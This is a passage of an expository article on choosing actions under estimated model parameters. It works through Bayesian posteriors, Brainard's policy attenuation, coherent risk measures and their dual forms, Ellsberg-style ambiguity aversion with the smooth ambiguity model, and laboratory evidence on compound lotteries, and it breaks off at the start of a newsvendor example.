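# Choosing under an estimated model: risk functionals over uncertain parameters

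## From a point estimate to a distribution over models

Decision-making under parameter uncertainty means choosing an action whose consequences depend on a quantity known only from an estimate. An insurer sets aside capital against claims whose frequency it has estimated from a few years of records, while a central bank changes its interest rate without knowing exactly how strongly inflation will respond. The usual shortcut, which statisticians call the plug-in rule, is to estimate the unknown quantity and take the action that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. This rule is easy to compute and often good enough, but it ignores everything else in the data, in particular how far off the estimate might be.

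The alternative to a point estimate is to keep a whole probability distribution over the unknown quantity. This approach comes from Bayesian statistics and now has its own literatures in finance, operations research and monetary economics. Each action then has a distribution of losses, and comparing actions requires a rule, called a risk functional, that reduces each distribution to one number. The plain average is one such rule, and the average over the worst 5 per cent of cases is another. The choice of functional matters and so, less obviously, does where the decision-maker applies it.

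### The decision problem and the posterior

A decision-maker picks an action a, an outcome ξ occurs, and the cost is h(a, ξ). The outcome is random. Its distribution P_θ belongs to an assumed family, and the parameter θ picks out one member of that family. Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, write the expected cost of an action under a given θ as

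H(a, θ) = E_θ[h(a, ξ)].

Someone who knew θ, and cared only about averages, would minimise H and be done. Someone who has only a dataset D starts from a prior distribution p(θ), which expresses what seemed plausible before the data came in, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The result is the posterior. Each value of θ gains or loses weight according to how probable it made the data that turned up.

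A machine breaks down in any given year with probability θ, and a breakdown costs 100. Machines of this type are either sound, with θ = 0.1, or faulty, with θ = 0.5, and the owner initially considers the two equally likely. Two years then pass without a breakdown. The probability of this is 0.9² = 0.81 for a sound machine and 0.5² = 0.25 for a faulty one, so the posterior weight on "sound" is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.25), or about 0.76. Rounding the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 simplifies the later arithmetic.

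Averaging the models over the posterior gives the mixture, or predictive distribution:

p(ξ | D) = ∫ p(ξ | θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

For the machine, the chance of a breakdown next year is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. An owner who plugs in the more likely grade uses 0.1. The mixture also makes outcomes dependent that are independent once θ is fixed. The chance of breakdowns in both of the next two years is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.058, nearly twice the 0.18² that independence would give, because a first breakdown is evidence that the machine is faulty.

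A decision-maker who minimises average cost needs only the posterior from the data. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that the best action is the one that would be optimal if the mixture were the known distribution of outcomes. A plug-in estimate can lead to "out-of-sample disappointment", where the true expected cost is higher than the computed one. For an action fixed in advance and a forecast based on raw frequencies, Simeone puts the probability of disappointment at one half in large samples. Any forecast centred on the truth is too optimistic about that often, so the more serious problem is that a point estimate gives no indication of how large the disappointment might be. Simeone notes that the mixture's average is a reliable forecast only if the assumed family and the prior are right.

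### Brainard's policymaker

The standard example of a posterior that changes the action comes from the economist William Brainard. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967) considers a policymaker who has one instrument and one target but does not know how strong the instrument is. Suppose the outcome is θa, where a is the setting of the instrument, the target is 1, and the loss is the squared miss, (θa − 1)². The policymaker's distribution for θ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5.

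The plug-in rule treats θ as 1 and sets a = 1. Averaging over θ instead splits the expected cost in two:

E[(θa − 1)²] = (a − 1)² + 0.25a².

The first term is the square of the average miss. The second is the variance of the outcome, which grows with a because a stronger dose of an uncertain medicine has a more uncertain effect. Setting the derivative 2(a − 1) + 0.5a to zero gives a = 0.8. At a = 1 the average outcome is on target, and the expected cost of 0.25 is all variance. At a = 0.8 the average outcome falls short by 0.2, which adds 0.04, but the variance drops to 0.16, for a total of 0.20. The total falls because a small reduction from the plug-in action lowers the variance in proportion to the reduction, while the average miss adds only the square of the reduction.

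For a general mean m and variance v, the best setting is m/(m² + v), which is the plug-in setting 1/m multiplied by an attenuation factor of m²/(m² + v). Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020) derive the same factor for a central bank in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*. When the factor is close to 1, adjusting for uncertainty gains little. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the factor is 0.99, and the adjustment lowers the expected cost from 0.0100 to 0.0099.

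The attenuation depends on which part of the model is uncertain. Suppose the outcome is θa + ε, where ε is an independent shock with mean zero. The variance of ε adds the same amount to the expected loss of every action, so the best action stays at 0.8. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, therefore warns against reading Brainard's result as a general case for caution. The attenuation can even reverse if θ and ε are correlated, as Brainard noted. If their covariance is c, the best action becomes (1 − c)/1.25. It returns to 1 when c = −0.25 and exceeds 1 when c is more negative, because the action now also hedges against the shock.

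A different complication arises when other people react to the policymaker's rule. Dupraz and his co-authors study a central bank that wants inflation on target, where inflation depends partly on what firms expect it to be. With Brainard's numbers in their model and a shock that pushes inflation one point too high, a bank that takes expectations as given offsets 80 per cent of the gap and tolerates an average overshoot of 0.2. But if firms saw the shock coming, they expect the overshoot and build it into their prices, which widens the gap, of which the bank again offsets 80 per cent, and so on. This process settles where expectations are 0.25 too high, the gap is 1.25 and the bank moves its rate by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. That is the plug-in action, but inflation still ends up 0.25 above target on average. The expected loss is 0.3125, against 0.25 for a bank that firms know will ignore its uncertainty.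 Brainard's arithmetic is still correct, because it assumes that everything except θ stays fixed, but that is a strong assumption when people react to the policymaker's rule.

### When averaging makes no difference

Brainard's cost is quadratic in θ, and that is how the variance gets into the answer. Where the expected cost is linear in θ, so that H(a, θ) = b(a) + c(a)θ for each action, averaging gives

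E[H(a, θ)] = b(a) + c(a)E[θ] = H(a, E[θ]).

The best action on average is the plug-in action at the posterior mean, so the rest of the posterior, including its spread, does not affect the decision. The machine's expected cost is 100θ, which averages to 18 over the posterior, the same as for a machine whose breakdown probability is known to be 0.18. An owner who had been using the likelier grade and an expected cost of 10 gains only a better point estimate from the posterior.

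Whether the cost is linear depends on how the parameter is written, so the mean to plug in is the posterior mean of a quantity in which the cost is linear. An engineer might describe the same two grades by their average time to a breakdown, 10 years and 2 years. The posterior mean of that time is 8.4 years, and plugging it in gives a yearly breakdown probability of 1/8.4, or 0.12, instead of the correct 0.18.

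### Functionals other than the mean

A decision-maker who wants to give large costs more weight than the average does needs a different functional. In the table, X is a cost, s is the share of cases counted as worst (0.05 for the worst 5 per cent), and w and η set how strong the risk aversion is. The values are for next year's cost from the machine, which under the mixture is 100 with probability 0.18 and otherwise 0.

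| Functional | Definition | Value for the machine | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[X] | 18 | yes |
| Mean-variance | E[X] + w Var[X] | 32.76 (w = 0.01) | no |
| VaR | smallest t with P(X ≤ t) ≥ 1 − s | 0 (s = 0.2) | no |
| CVaR | (1/s) ∫₀ˢ VaR_u(X) du | 90 (s = 0.2) | yes |
| Entropic risk | (1/η) log E[exp(ηX)] | 26.95 (η = 0.01) | no |
| EVaR | lowest value over t > 0 of (1/t)(log E[exp(tX)] − log s) | 98.4 (s = 0.2) | yes |

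The VaR is zero because it is the 80th percentile of the cost, and the machine runs without cost in 82 per cent of cases. It would still be zero if a breakdown cost a million. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, count this among the measure's serious defects, because VaR can fail to reflect large losses beyond the threshold.

CVaR averages the cost over the entire worst share of cases. Here the worst 20 per cent consists of 18 percentage points with a breakdown and 2 without, so CVaR is 18 × 100/20 = 90. Textbooks often define CVaR as the average cost given that the cost is at or above VaR. Here that definition gives 18, because VaR is zero and every case qualifies. Wu and colleagues restrict the conditional definition to distributions with no lump of probability at VaR, and define CVaR in general by the integral in the table.

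EVaR, the entropic value-at-risk, is the newest of the six. Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced it in *Entropic Value‐at‐Risk* (2012) as the tightest upper bound on VaR and CVaR that can be derived from the Chernoff inequality, which is a standard bound on tail probabilities in terms of E[exp(tX)]. EVaR always lies between CVaR and the worst possible cost. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) recommends it partly because it ranges from the mean at s = 1 to the worst case as s goes to zero.

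The last column refers to four conditions that Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999. A functional ρ is coherent if it satisfies all of them:

- if X never costs more than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) (monotonicity);
- adding a sure cost c raises ρ by exactly c (translation invariance);
- multiplying every cost by a positive factor multiplies ρ by that factor (positive homogeneity);
- ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so pooling two risks never makes them look worse than they do apart (subadditivity).

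Mean-variance fails monotonicity. With w = 1, a cost of 0 or 10 decided by a fair coin scores 5 + 25 = 30, while a certain cost of 10 scores 10, although the coin toss never costs more. VaR fails subadditivity. Two independent losses of 100, each with probability 0.04, both have a VaR of zero at the 95th percentile, but the chance of at least one of them is 0.078, so the pair has a VaR of 100. CVaR over the worst 5 per cent is 80 for each loss and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160. Entropic risk fails positive homogeneity because doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling η and then doubling the result, so the risk more than doubles.

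It is debatable how much that last failure should count against entropic risk. Föllmer and Weber regard positive homogeneity as the least convincing of the four conditions, because under it a position acceptable at one size is acceptable at any size. They prefer the weaker requirement of convexity, which entropic risk meets. Convexity requires that the risk of a weighted average of two positions be no greater than the same weighted average of their separate risks.

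### The same functionals as worst cases

An old objection to everything so far is that it needs a probability distribution over θ. Barlevy reviews this objection to Brainard's approach. Policymakers who don't understand the economy well enough to model it can hardly put exact probabilities on the candidate models, so some economists have suggested minimising the largest loss that any candidate model implies.

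Barlevy illustrates this with a puzzle of Richard Bellman's. A hiker wakes up in a dense forest, one mile from a straight road, and doesn't remember which direction it is in. Walking a mile out and then around the circle reaches the road within 7.28 miles whatever the direction, and a cleverer path guarantees reaching it within 6.40. Neither guarantee requires assigning probabilities to the directions. Economists don't have a set of possibilities fixed by geometry, as the hiker does. In practice, as Barlevy explains, they start from a benchmark model and then either admit every model within some distance of it or apply a penalty that grows with the distance. Both constructions are risk functionals in another form.

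Write P for the decision-maker's distribution and Q for an alternative to it. CVaR has the dual form

CVaR_s(X) = max { E_Q[X] : Q ≤ P/s },

where the constraint means that Q may give no event more than 1/s times its probability under P. For the machine with s = 0.2, the worst permitted reweighting multiplies the breakdown probability by five, from 0.18 to 0.9, and the expected cost becomes 90.

Entropic risk replaces the cap with a charge:

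(1/η) log E_P[exp(ηX)] = max { E_Q[X] − (1/η) KL(Q‖P) }.

Here KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)] is the relative entropy, which is zero when Q equals P and grows as they diverge. The maximising Q multiplies each outcome's probability under P by a factor proportional to exp(ηX). With η = 0.01, the breakdown probability rises to 0.374 and the expected cost to 37.37. Subtracting the penalty of 10.42 gives the 26.95 in the table. A larger η reduces the penalty on models far from P, so η can be read as aversion to risk or as distrust of P in the same formula.

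EVaR puts a hard limit on the same distance:

EVaR_s(X) = max { E_Q[X] : KL(Q‖P) ≤ −log s }.

With s = 0.2 the limit is 1.61. A distribution under which breakdown is certain lies at distance 1.71, just beyond the limit, so the worst permitted probability of breakdown is 0.984. The choice of s therefore sets the size of an ambiguity set around P.

These dual forms answer part of the objection, because the decision-maker no longer has to believe P exactly. But in all three, Q must give zero probability to anything P rules out. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) calls this the blind spot of EVaR, whose value does not depend on the cost in states to which P gives zero probability. If there is a third grade of machine that breaks down nine years in ten, and the owner's prior left it out, no setting of s or η will include it.

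Under the worst-case form, more aversion to risk can lead to a stronger policy in Brainard's problem. Let θ be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, which gives the required mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.5. At a = 0.8 the squared miss is 0.36 if the instrument is weak and 0.04 if it is strong. At a = 1 it is 0.25 either way. A policymaker who minimises the average chooses 0.8, but one who minimises the worst case chooses 1, as does one who minimises CVaR over any worst share up to two-thirds. The bad case here is a weak instrument used too gently, so guarding harder against a wrong θ brings the policymaker back to the plug-in action. Barlevy finds that the direction also varies across the wider literature. Early work mostly found that worst-case policy called for stronger responses, but Barlevy attributes this to the particular models used, since in others the worst-case policy is attenuated,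 as Brainard's was.

### Four places to put the functional

If the functional ρ is not the mean, "use the posterior" does not fully specify how to evaluate a choice. The outcome is uncertain given θ, and θ is itself uncertain, so the decision-maker can apply ρ in at least four ways.

The *plug-in objective* applies ρ to the cost under the model P_θ̂, where θ̂ is the point estimate. The *mixture objective* applies ρ to the cost under the mixture. The *outer objective* takes the expected cost H(a, θ) for each θ, then applies ρ to the distribution of H(a, θ) under the posterior. Wu and colleagues propose this objective under the name Bayesian risk optimization. The *two-level objective* applies an inner functional to the cost for each θ and an outer functional to the results.

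In the machine example, CVaR covers the worst 20 per cent of cases, and the point estimate is the likelier grade. Under the plug-in objective, a breakdown has probability 0.1 and so accounts for half of the worst fifth of cases, which makes CVaR 50. Under the mixture it is 90, as before. For the outer objective, the expected costs are 10 with weight 0.8 and 50 with weight 0.2. The worst fifth of the posterior is the faulty grade, so the result is 50. For the two-level objective, the inner CVaR is 50 for a sound machine and 100 for a faulty one, so the outer CVaR is 100.

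The two 50s have nothing to do with each other. One is a tail cost on the assumption that the machine is sound, and the other is an average cost on the assumption that it is faulty. Changing the worst share pulls them apart:

| Worst share | Plug-in | Mixture | Outer | Two-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 10 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 50% | 20 | 36 | 26 | 52 |
| 20% | 50 | 90 | 50 | 100 |
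| 10% | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The values in the outer column never rise above 50, however small the worst share gets, because they are calculated from expected costs, the largest of which is 50. But the owner will actually pay either 100 or nothing.

For a machine whose breakdown probability is certified to be 0.18, the mixture objective gives 90, the same as for the machine of unknown grade. The outer objective gives 18 for the certified machine and 50 for the other, so an owner who uses it would pay a premium for known odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. The two-level objective also favors the certified machine, but by a smaller margin, with 90 against 100.

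It is tempting to conclude that the two-level objective is always the most cautious, but it isn't. Suppose two models are equally likely. In one the cost is 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and in the other it is 90 for certain. With CVaR over the worst half, the inner values are 20 and 90, and the two-level objective gives 90. The worst half of the mixture also takes in the rare cost of 100, and its average is 91. Entropic risk is the tidy exception here. With the same η at both levels, the inner logarithm and the outer exponential cancel, and the two-level objective equals the mixture objective for any model and any posterior. (Averaging the inner values over the posterior, rather than taking their CVaR, is yet another option; for the machine it gives 60, well short of the mixture's 90.)

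The objectives also do not all converge to the same value as data accumulate. Suppose the machine is sound and the records eventually leave no doubt about it. The plug-in, mixture and two-level objectives all settle at 50, the CVaR of a sound machine over the worst fifth of cases, while the outer objective settles at 10, the expected cost. Wu and colleagues show that, for smooth families of models and in large samples, the outer objective with CVaR over the worst 20 per cent is roughly the posterior mean of the expected cost plus 1.4 times its posterior standard deviation. That margin shrinks like 1/√n as the number of observations n grows. With mean-variance as the functional, the margin shrinks like 1/n. The outer objective protects against misjudging the odds. That may be all that an owner of a thousand such machines needs, since luck evens out across the fleet but an error in θ does not.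 An owner with one machine, whom a single breakdown would ruin, gets less and less protection from the outer objective as the records grow longer.

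## Betting on an urn whose contents are unknown

An owner who uses the outer objective pays extra for known odds, even when the mixture is the same. Decision theorists have long argued about whether such a premium is reasonable, mostly using two urns that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds red and black balls in equal numbers, and the other holds them in an undisclosed proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on.

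Ellsberg's bets paid prizes, but the pattern carries over to costs, at least on paper, because a prize of 100 for drawing black is equivalent to a gift of 100 and a cost of 100 for drawing red. Someone who must pay 100 for drawing red would choose the known urn, and would choose it again if they had to pay for drawing black instead. No single probability of red explains both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than not in the unknown urn and the second implies the same of black.

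### One draw and two draws

Suppose the red share θ is 0.5 in the known urn and either 0.25 or 0.75, with equal weight, in the other. Averaging over the two possibilities gives 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5, so the two urns have the same mixture, and no functional of the mixture can distinguish the urns. Both have a mean of 50 and a CVaR of 100 over the worse half of cases.

The expected costs are 50 for the known urn and either 25 or 75 for the other, so an outer CVaR over the worse half of the posterior gives 50 against 75. A gambler who uses it would pay up to 25 to switch urns. (The two-level objective, with CVaR over the worse half at both levels, gives 100 for both urns, because a red share of 0.5 is already enough to fill the worse half with losses.)

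The mixtures do differ if the bet covers two draws and the first ball goes back into the urn before the second draw. The probability that both balls are red is 0.5² = 0.25 for the known urn and (0.25² + 0.75²)/2 = 0.3125 for the unknown one, whose draws are dependent under the mixture, like the machine's breakdowns. If each red ball costs 100, the average total is 100 for either urn. But the CVaR of the mixture over the worse half of cases is 150 for the known urn and 162.5 for the unknown one, so even a gambler with no special attitude to ambiguity has a reason to prefer the known urn.

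The gap per draw widens as the number of draws grows. Over a very long series, the average cost per draw settles at 50 for the known urn and at either 25 or 75 for the other, so the mixture's CVaR per draw approaches 50 for the known urn and 75 for the other. The outer objective gives these same values for a single draw, so in effect it treats one bet as if it were one of a great many on the same urn. *Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) discusses a similar explanation of Ellsberg's pattern, in which people who mostly meet risks in bundles may learn a rule that is right for bundles and keep applying it to a single draw.

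### The smooth ambiguity model

A widely used theory of a separate outer attitude comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. Converted to costs, their decision-maker chooses the action with the lowest value of

E_μ[ φ( E_θ[ℓ(X)] ) ].

The inner expectation is over outcomes for a given θ, and ℓ measures how bad each cost is. The outer expectation is over θ, using the decision-maker's beliefs μ, here the posterior. Both ℓ and φ are increasing functions. The curvature of ℓ represents the attitude to risk, and the curvature of φ represents the attitude to ambiguity. A convex φ gives extra weight to models with a high expected loss. If φ is linear, the two expectations combine into one and the decision-maker uses the mixture.

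Klibanoff and colleagues derive this form from three axioms:

1. When the odds are known, the decision-maker minimises an expected loss, with some loss function ℓ.
2. The decision-maker also minimises an expected loss in bets on which θ is true, but possibly with a different loss function, v.
3. The decision-maker values an action like a bet on θ that charges, for each θ, the sure amount that is exactly as bad as the action would be under that θ.

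So φ is v applied to the inverse of ℓ, and it is convex when v is more convex than ℓ. Ambiguity aversion in this theory means being more risk-averse about which model is true than about a draw from a known urn.

The exponential case leads back to a familiar functional. Klibanoff and colleagues show that φ must be linear or exponential if adding the same loss to every outcome of two actions never changes which of them the decision-maker prefers. Take ℓ(x) = x, so that the inner expectation is the expected cost H(a, θ), and φ(x) = exp(ηx) with η > 0. The criterion becomes E_μ[exp(ηH(a, θ))]. Applying the inverse of φ turns this back into units of cost without changing the ranking of actions:

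(1/η) log E_μ[exp(ηH(a, θ))].

This is the entropic risk of the expected cost across models, which is the outer objective with entropic risk as its functional. By the dual form given earlier, η also measures distrust of the posterior weights. For the known urn the value is 50 for every η. For the other urn it is 53.1 with η = 0.01, 56.0 with η = 0.02 and 68.1 with η = 0.1, and it approaches the worst case of 75 as η grows. The limit is the rule of minimising the worst expected cost over a set of models, for which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989. Outer CVaR is a version of that older rule, since it is a worst case over reweightings of the posterior and no choice of φ reproduces it.

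If the gambler is also averse to the risk of the draw itself, a premium for known odds arises only from the difference between that aversion and the aversion to not knowing the urn's contents. With entropic risk at both levels and η = 0.01 in each, both urns have a risk of 62.0, because the outer exponential cancels the inner logarithm. Increasing the outer η to 0.02 leaves the known urn at 62.0 and raises the unknown urn to 64.6.

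The second axiom is awkward in practice because people can rarely bet on which model is true. An insurance policy, for example, pays out on claims, not on the true claim frequency. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the same criterion without such bets, using six axioms about ordinary actions. They require θ to be identifiable, meaning that some observation would reveal it, such as opening the urn or drawing from it forever.

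Denti and Pomatto's main axiom builds on Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two actions have the same consequences whenever some event fails to occur, the choice between them should not depend on what those consequences are. Ellsberg-style choices violate the principle for events like "the ball is red", but a decision-maker can still follow it for events like "the red share is 0.75". Denti and Pomatto interpret the events for which the principle holds as the hypotheses the decision-maker has in mind. If one action is better than another under every hypothesis, their axiom requires that combining each with the same third action, in the same proportions, never reverses the ranking. It permits a reversal if the better action depends on the hypothesis.

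In the unknown urn, a cost on red and a cost on black are equally bad overall, but the cost on red is the better bet if the red share is 0.25, and the cost on black is better if it is 0.75. Tossing a fair coin to choose the costly colour makes the expected cost 50 under either share. An ambiguity-averse gambler therefore prefers the coin toss to either bet, while someone who minimises the average cost is indifferent between all three.

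Denti and Pomatto also show that an observer could recover the beliefs and both attitudes from choices alone, unless φ is linear, in which case the observer could recover only the mixture. Their criterion can also be written as one predictive distribution and the information the decision-maker would need to trust it. For the urn, the distribution gives red a 0.5 chance, and the missing information is the urn's composition. Strictly, the theorem needs a prior that gives no single composition positive probability, so it applies to an urn whose red share could lie anywhere in a range.

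### Should beliefs reduce to the mixture?

Expected-utility theory, which Savage extended to subjective probabilities, cannot account for a premium on known odds. A gambler who gives equal weights to 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of red thereby gives red an overall probability of 0.5. Since 100 is the only amount at stake, the two bets have the same distribution of costs on those beliefs, and the gambler gains nothing by paying the 25 that he or she would pay to switch urns.

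A third urn, with a certified red share of 0.6, makes the problem worse. Its outer CVaR is 60, so the gambler prefers it to the unknown urn, whose outer CVaR is 75. The gambler thus chooses a 60 per cent chance of losing 100 over what they estimate to be a 50 per cent chance of the same loss. People behave somewhat like this. Jabarian (2022) reports an experiment in which subjects avoided ambiguous bets in favour of risky ones that were objectively worse for them.

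Klibanoff and colleagues defend the premium by pointing to the quality of the information. Someone whose best guess is a 20 per cent chance may consider it far less well informed than a 20 per cent chance in a lottery, and may want to act on it more cautiously. Some evidence suggests that people keep this attitude when they understand the situation better. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2024), further clarification of the decision problem moved subjects' choices towards models of ambiguity aversion. But even if the attitude is appealing, the gambler with the 0.6 urn still takes the worse bet by their own numbers. The defence is stronger if the gambler doesn't fully believe the equal weights, but then the obvious next step is to put a distribution on the weights as well.

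This is the start of a regress that Denti and Pomatto trace back to Savage. If a decision-maker has beliefs about θ, there seems to be no reason not to add beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. The extra layers make no difference under plain averaging, because they all collapse into one mixture, but the number of layers can change the answer under CVaR. With equal weights on 0.25 and 0.75, an outer CVaR over the worst 80 per cent of the posterior is 56.25. If the weight on 0.75 is instead either 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, it is still 0.5 on average, but the outer CVaR is 43.75 in the first case and 68.75 in the second. A further CVaR over the worst 80 per cent of these gives 59.4.

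Denti and Pomatto avoid the regress by insisting that θ is a fact, such as the contents of the urn. A belief about θ is then an ordinary belief about something one could check, whereas there is no such fact about which weights are "right". This argument works well for a single urn but is less decisive when one unknown fact determines the odds of another.

### Epstein's thought experiments

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, builds a case of this kind from Ellsberg's three-colour urn. A first urn holds three labelled balls. One label is r, and each of the other two is b or g. The label drawn determines the contents of the main urn: one ball each of red, blue and green for r, one red and two blue for b, and one red and two green for g. Red and r both have a known chance of one-third, while the other colours and labels do not. So someone who prefers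 betting on red to betting on blue should also prefer betting on r to betting on b. But if θ is the composition of the main urn, a bet on a label is a bet on θ, and the second axiom requires the gambler to evaluate it by expected loss. Epstein adds that if the two urns should be treated differently, the labels should be considered more ambiguous, because the gambler knows nothing about the split between b and g.

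Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that θ should instead be the contents of the label urn, because the gambler has some information about them. They use six labels. Two are r, and the other four are b or g in unknown proportion, so there can be four, three, two, one or no b labels. The chance of blue is then 5/9, 4/9, 3/9, 2/9 or 1/9, and the chance of label b is 4/6, 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 or 0. The chance of label b varies more, so the labels are indeed more ambiguous. With equal weights on the five possibilities and an outer CVaR over the worst two-fifths, a cost of 100 has a value of 33.3 on red, 50 on blue and 58.3 on label b.

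The same change of θ also answers an objection about measuring φ. Klibanoff and colleagues regard φ as a personal trait that a researcher could measure with urns and then use in a model of financial markets. Suppose the gambler learns that the label urn holds a minimum number of both b and g labels. A bet on blue becomes less ambiguous, but by symmetry the three compositions of the main urn each keep a weight of one-third. Epstein concludes that φ would have to change to explain the gambler's new behaviour. If θ is the contents of the label urn, the gambler's beliefs change instead. With six labels, learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out the two extreme possibilities, and the CVaR of a cost on blue falls from 50 to 42.6.

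Epstein anticipated this reply and objected that if the first urn exists only in the gambler's mind, a modeller who is free to enlarge θ can always protect the second axiom from refutation. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that experimenters can test the axiom with two physical urns, and that the information available to the gambler should determine θ before anyone sees the choices. This defends the theory, but the results then depend heavily on the choice of θ. With the same CVaR, the cost on blue is 61.1 if θ is the composition of the main urn and 50 if θ is the contents of the label urn. The mixture gives blue a probability of one-third in both cases, so it can't show which θ to use. An analyst who applies an outer functional to a model with several layers of unknown parameters faces the same choice.

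Epstein also argues that the theory makes ambiguity aversion a mistake about probabilities. Suppose the gambler learns that a fair coin decided whether the two-colour urn's red share was 0.25 or 0.75. This confirms the equal weights, so neither μ nor φ should change, and the premium remains even though the gambler now knows the odds at both stages. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that the news does change the beliefs, because the gambler now knows the odds of the whole process. No ambiguity is left, so the theory reduces to expected loss and the outer CVaR of the urn drops from 75 to 50.

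On this view, the source of the weights matters as well as their size. An owner who knows that the factory makes one faulty machine in five should use the mixture, while an owner who chose the same weights by judgement has at least an argument for an outer functional. Most posteriors combine both kinds of information, and Bayes' rule does not distinguish between them.

Another of Epstein's thought experiments, about hedging, uses two urns with unknown contents. Different people filled them independently, each with a red share of 0.25 or 0.75. The gambler can bet on the first urn or let a fair coin decide which urn to use. The expected cost is 25 or 75 for the first urn, and 25, 50, 50 or 75 for the coin. Epstein finds indifference plausible because neither urn offsets the other, and the worst-case rule gives 75 for both options. But entropic risk over models with η = 0.02 gives 56.0 for the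 first urn and 53.1 for the coin.

Klibanoff and colleagues defend the lower figure as ordinary diversification, citing an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji that found evidence of the same preference in ambiguity-averse people. For estimated parameters, diversification seems the better guide. Under a rule that considers only the worst model, spreading the stakes over separately estimated risks does not lower the figure. Under outer CVaR over the worse half it does, with 62.5 for the coin against 75.

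### Compound lotteries in the laboratory

Whether ambiguity-averse people are in fact failing to multiply probabilities is an empirical question. Halevy tested it with four urns of ten balls each:

- Urn 1 held five red and five black balls.
- Urn 2 held an undisclosed mix.
- For urn 3, a draw from eleven tickets numbered 0 to 10 fixed the number of red balls.
- Urn 4 was all red or all black, with equal probability.

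Subjects picked a colour for each urn and won a prize if it came up. The chance of winning was 0.5 for urns 1, 3 and 4, so anyone who reduces compound lotteries by multiplying out the stages should value these three equally. Each subject named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and sold it if a random offer was higher. The prize was 2 Canadian dollars for 104 subjects and 20 for another 38. In the 20-dollar group, the average prices were $8.37, $6.66, $7.25 and $7.74 for urns 1 to 4.

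Of the 23 subjects who priced urns 1, 3 and 4 equally, 22 gave urn 2 the same price. Of the 119 who did not price those three urns equally, 113 priced urn 2 differently from urn 1. Halevy concludes that a theory describing ambiguity aversion should also account for failures to reduce compound lotteries.

The design may account for part of this association. The price of urn 1 enters both comparisons, so one careless answer can make a subject look both sensitive to ambiguity and unable to reduce lotteries. Of the 22 fully consistent subjects, 17 simply named half the prize for every urn, although the association remains significant without them. The subjects who failed to reduce lotteries did so in different ways. Halevy assigns 58 to a theory in which urns 1 and 4 are equally good but urn 3 is not, and another 58 to theories in which the value rises or falls steadily from urn 1 through urn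 3 to urn 4.

Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, made a similar comparison with 115 students in France, using urns of two balls and a prize of €50. They included 75 students from an elite engineering school to test whether mathematical training makes a difference. Subjects chose between each bet and a range of sure amounts. To fill the ambiguous urn, one participant blindly drew two balls from a bag of twelve balls of undisclosed colours. One of the three compound lotteries imitated this procedure with a bag whose contents were known.

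| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues, engineers | Abdellaoui and colleagues, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 142 | 75 | 40 |
| Reduced compound lotteries | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Neutral to ambiguity | 28 | 15 | 15 |
| Both | 22 | 7 | 6 |

The association is weaker here. Of the 17 students who reduced compound lotteries, four were averse to ambiguity. All four were engineers, which is suggestive, but the number is small. The evidence in the other direction is firmer, since 17 of the 30 students who were neutral to ambiguity failed to reduce compound lotteries, compared with 6 of 28 in Halevy's data. The engineers were no better than the others at reducing them, and a smaller share of the engineers were neutral to ambiguity.

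Later experiments have separated the two attitudes further. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), a study of students and policy makers, found that most subjects reduced compound lotteries when the probabilities were objective and simple enough. The link between attitudes to compound uncertainty and attitudes to ambiguity was much stronger when the second layer of uncertainty was subjective.

*On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion* (2024) reports an experiment that trained one group of subjects to reduce compound lotteries and taught a control group something unrelated. Aversion to compound risk almost disappeared in the trained group, but aversion to ambiguity hardly changed. The usual correlation between the two was strong only in the control group. This is good evidence that ambiguity aversion isn't just a result of poor arithmetic. It doesn't make the premium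 reasonable, since someone who calculates the probabilities correctly can still choose the 0.6 urn.

People may also respond differently when the size of the payoff is unknown. *An experiment on outcome uncertainty* (Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that subjects valued uncertain payoffs more highly under ambiguity than under compound risk, the opposite of Ellsberg's pattern. About 60 per cent of choices were consistent with expected utility. The plug-in rule, a simpler heuristic, fitted the other 40 per cent better. Under this rule, subjects form a point estimate of the unknown payoff and evaluate the bet as if the estimate were correct.

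## Ordering stock when the demand rate is estimated

A shop manager must order a season's stock before knowing demand. Each unsold unit costs 3 to hold, and each unit of unmet demand costs 8. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers in the morning. Because the manager chooses a quantity, uncertainty about demand can change the order by a little or a lot.

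If the order is x and demand turns out to be ξ, the cost is

h(x, ξ) = 3 max(x − ξ, 0) + 8 max(ξ − x, 0).

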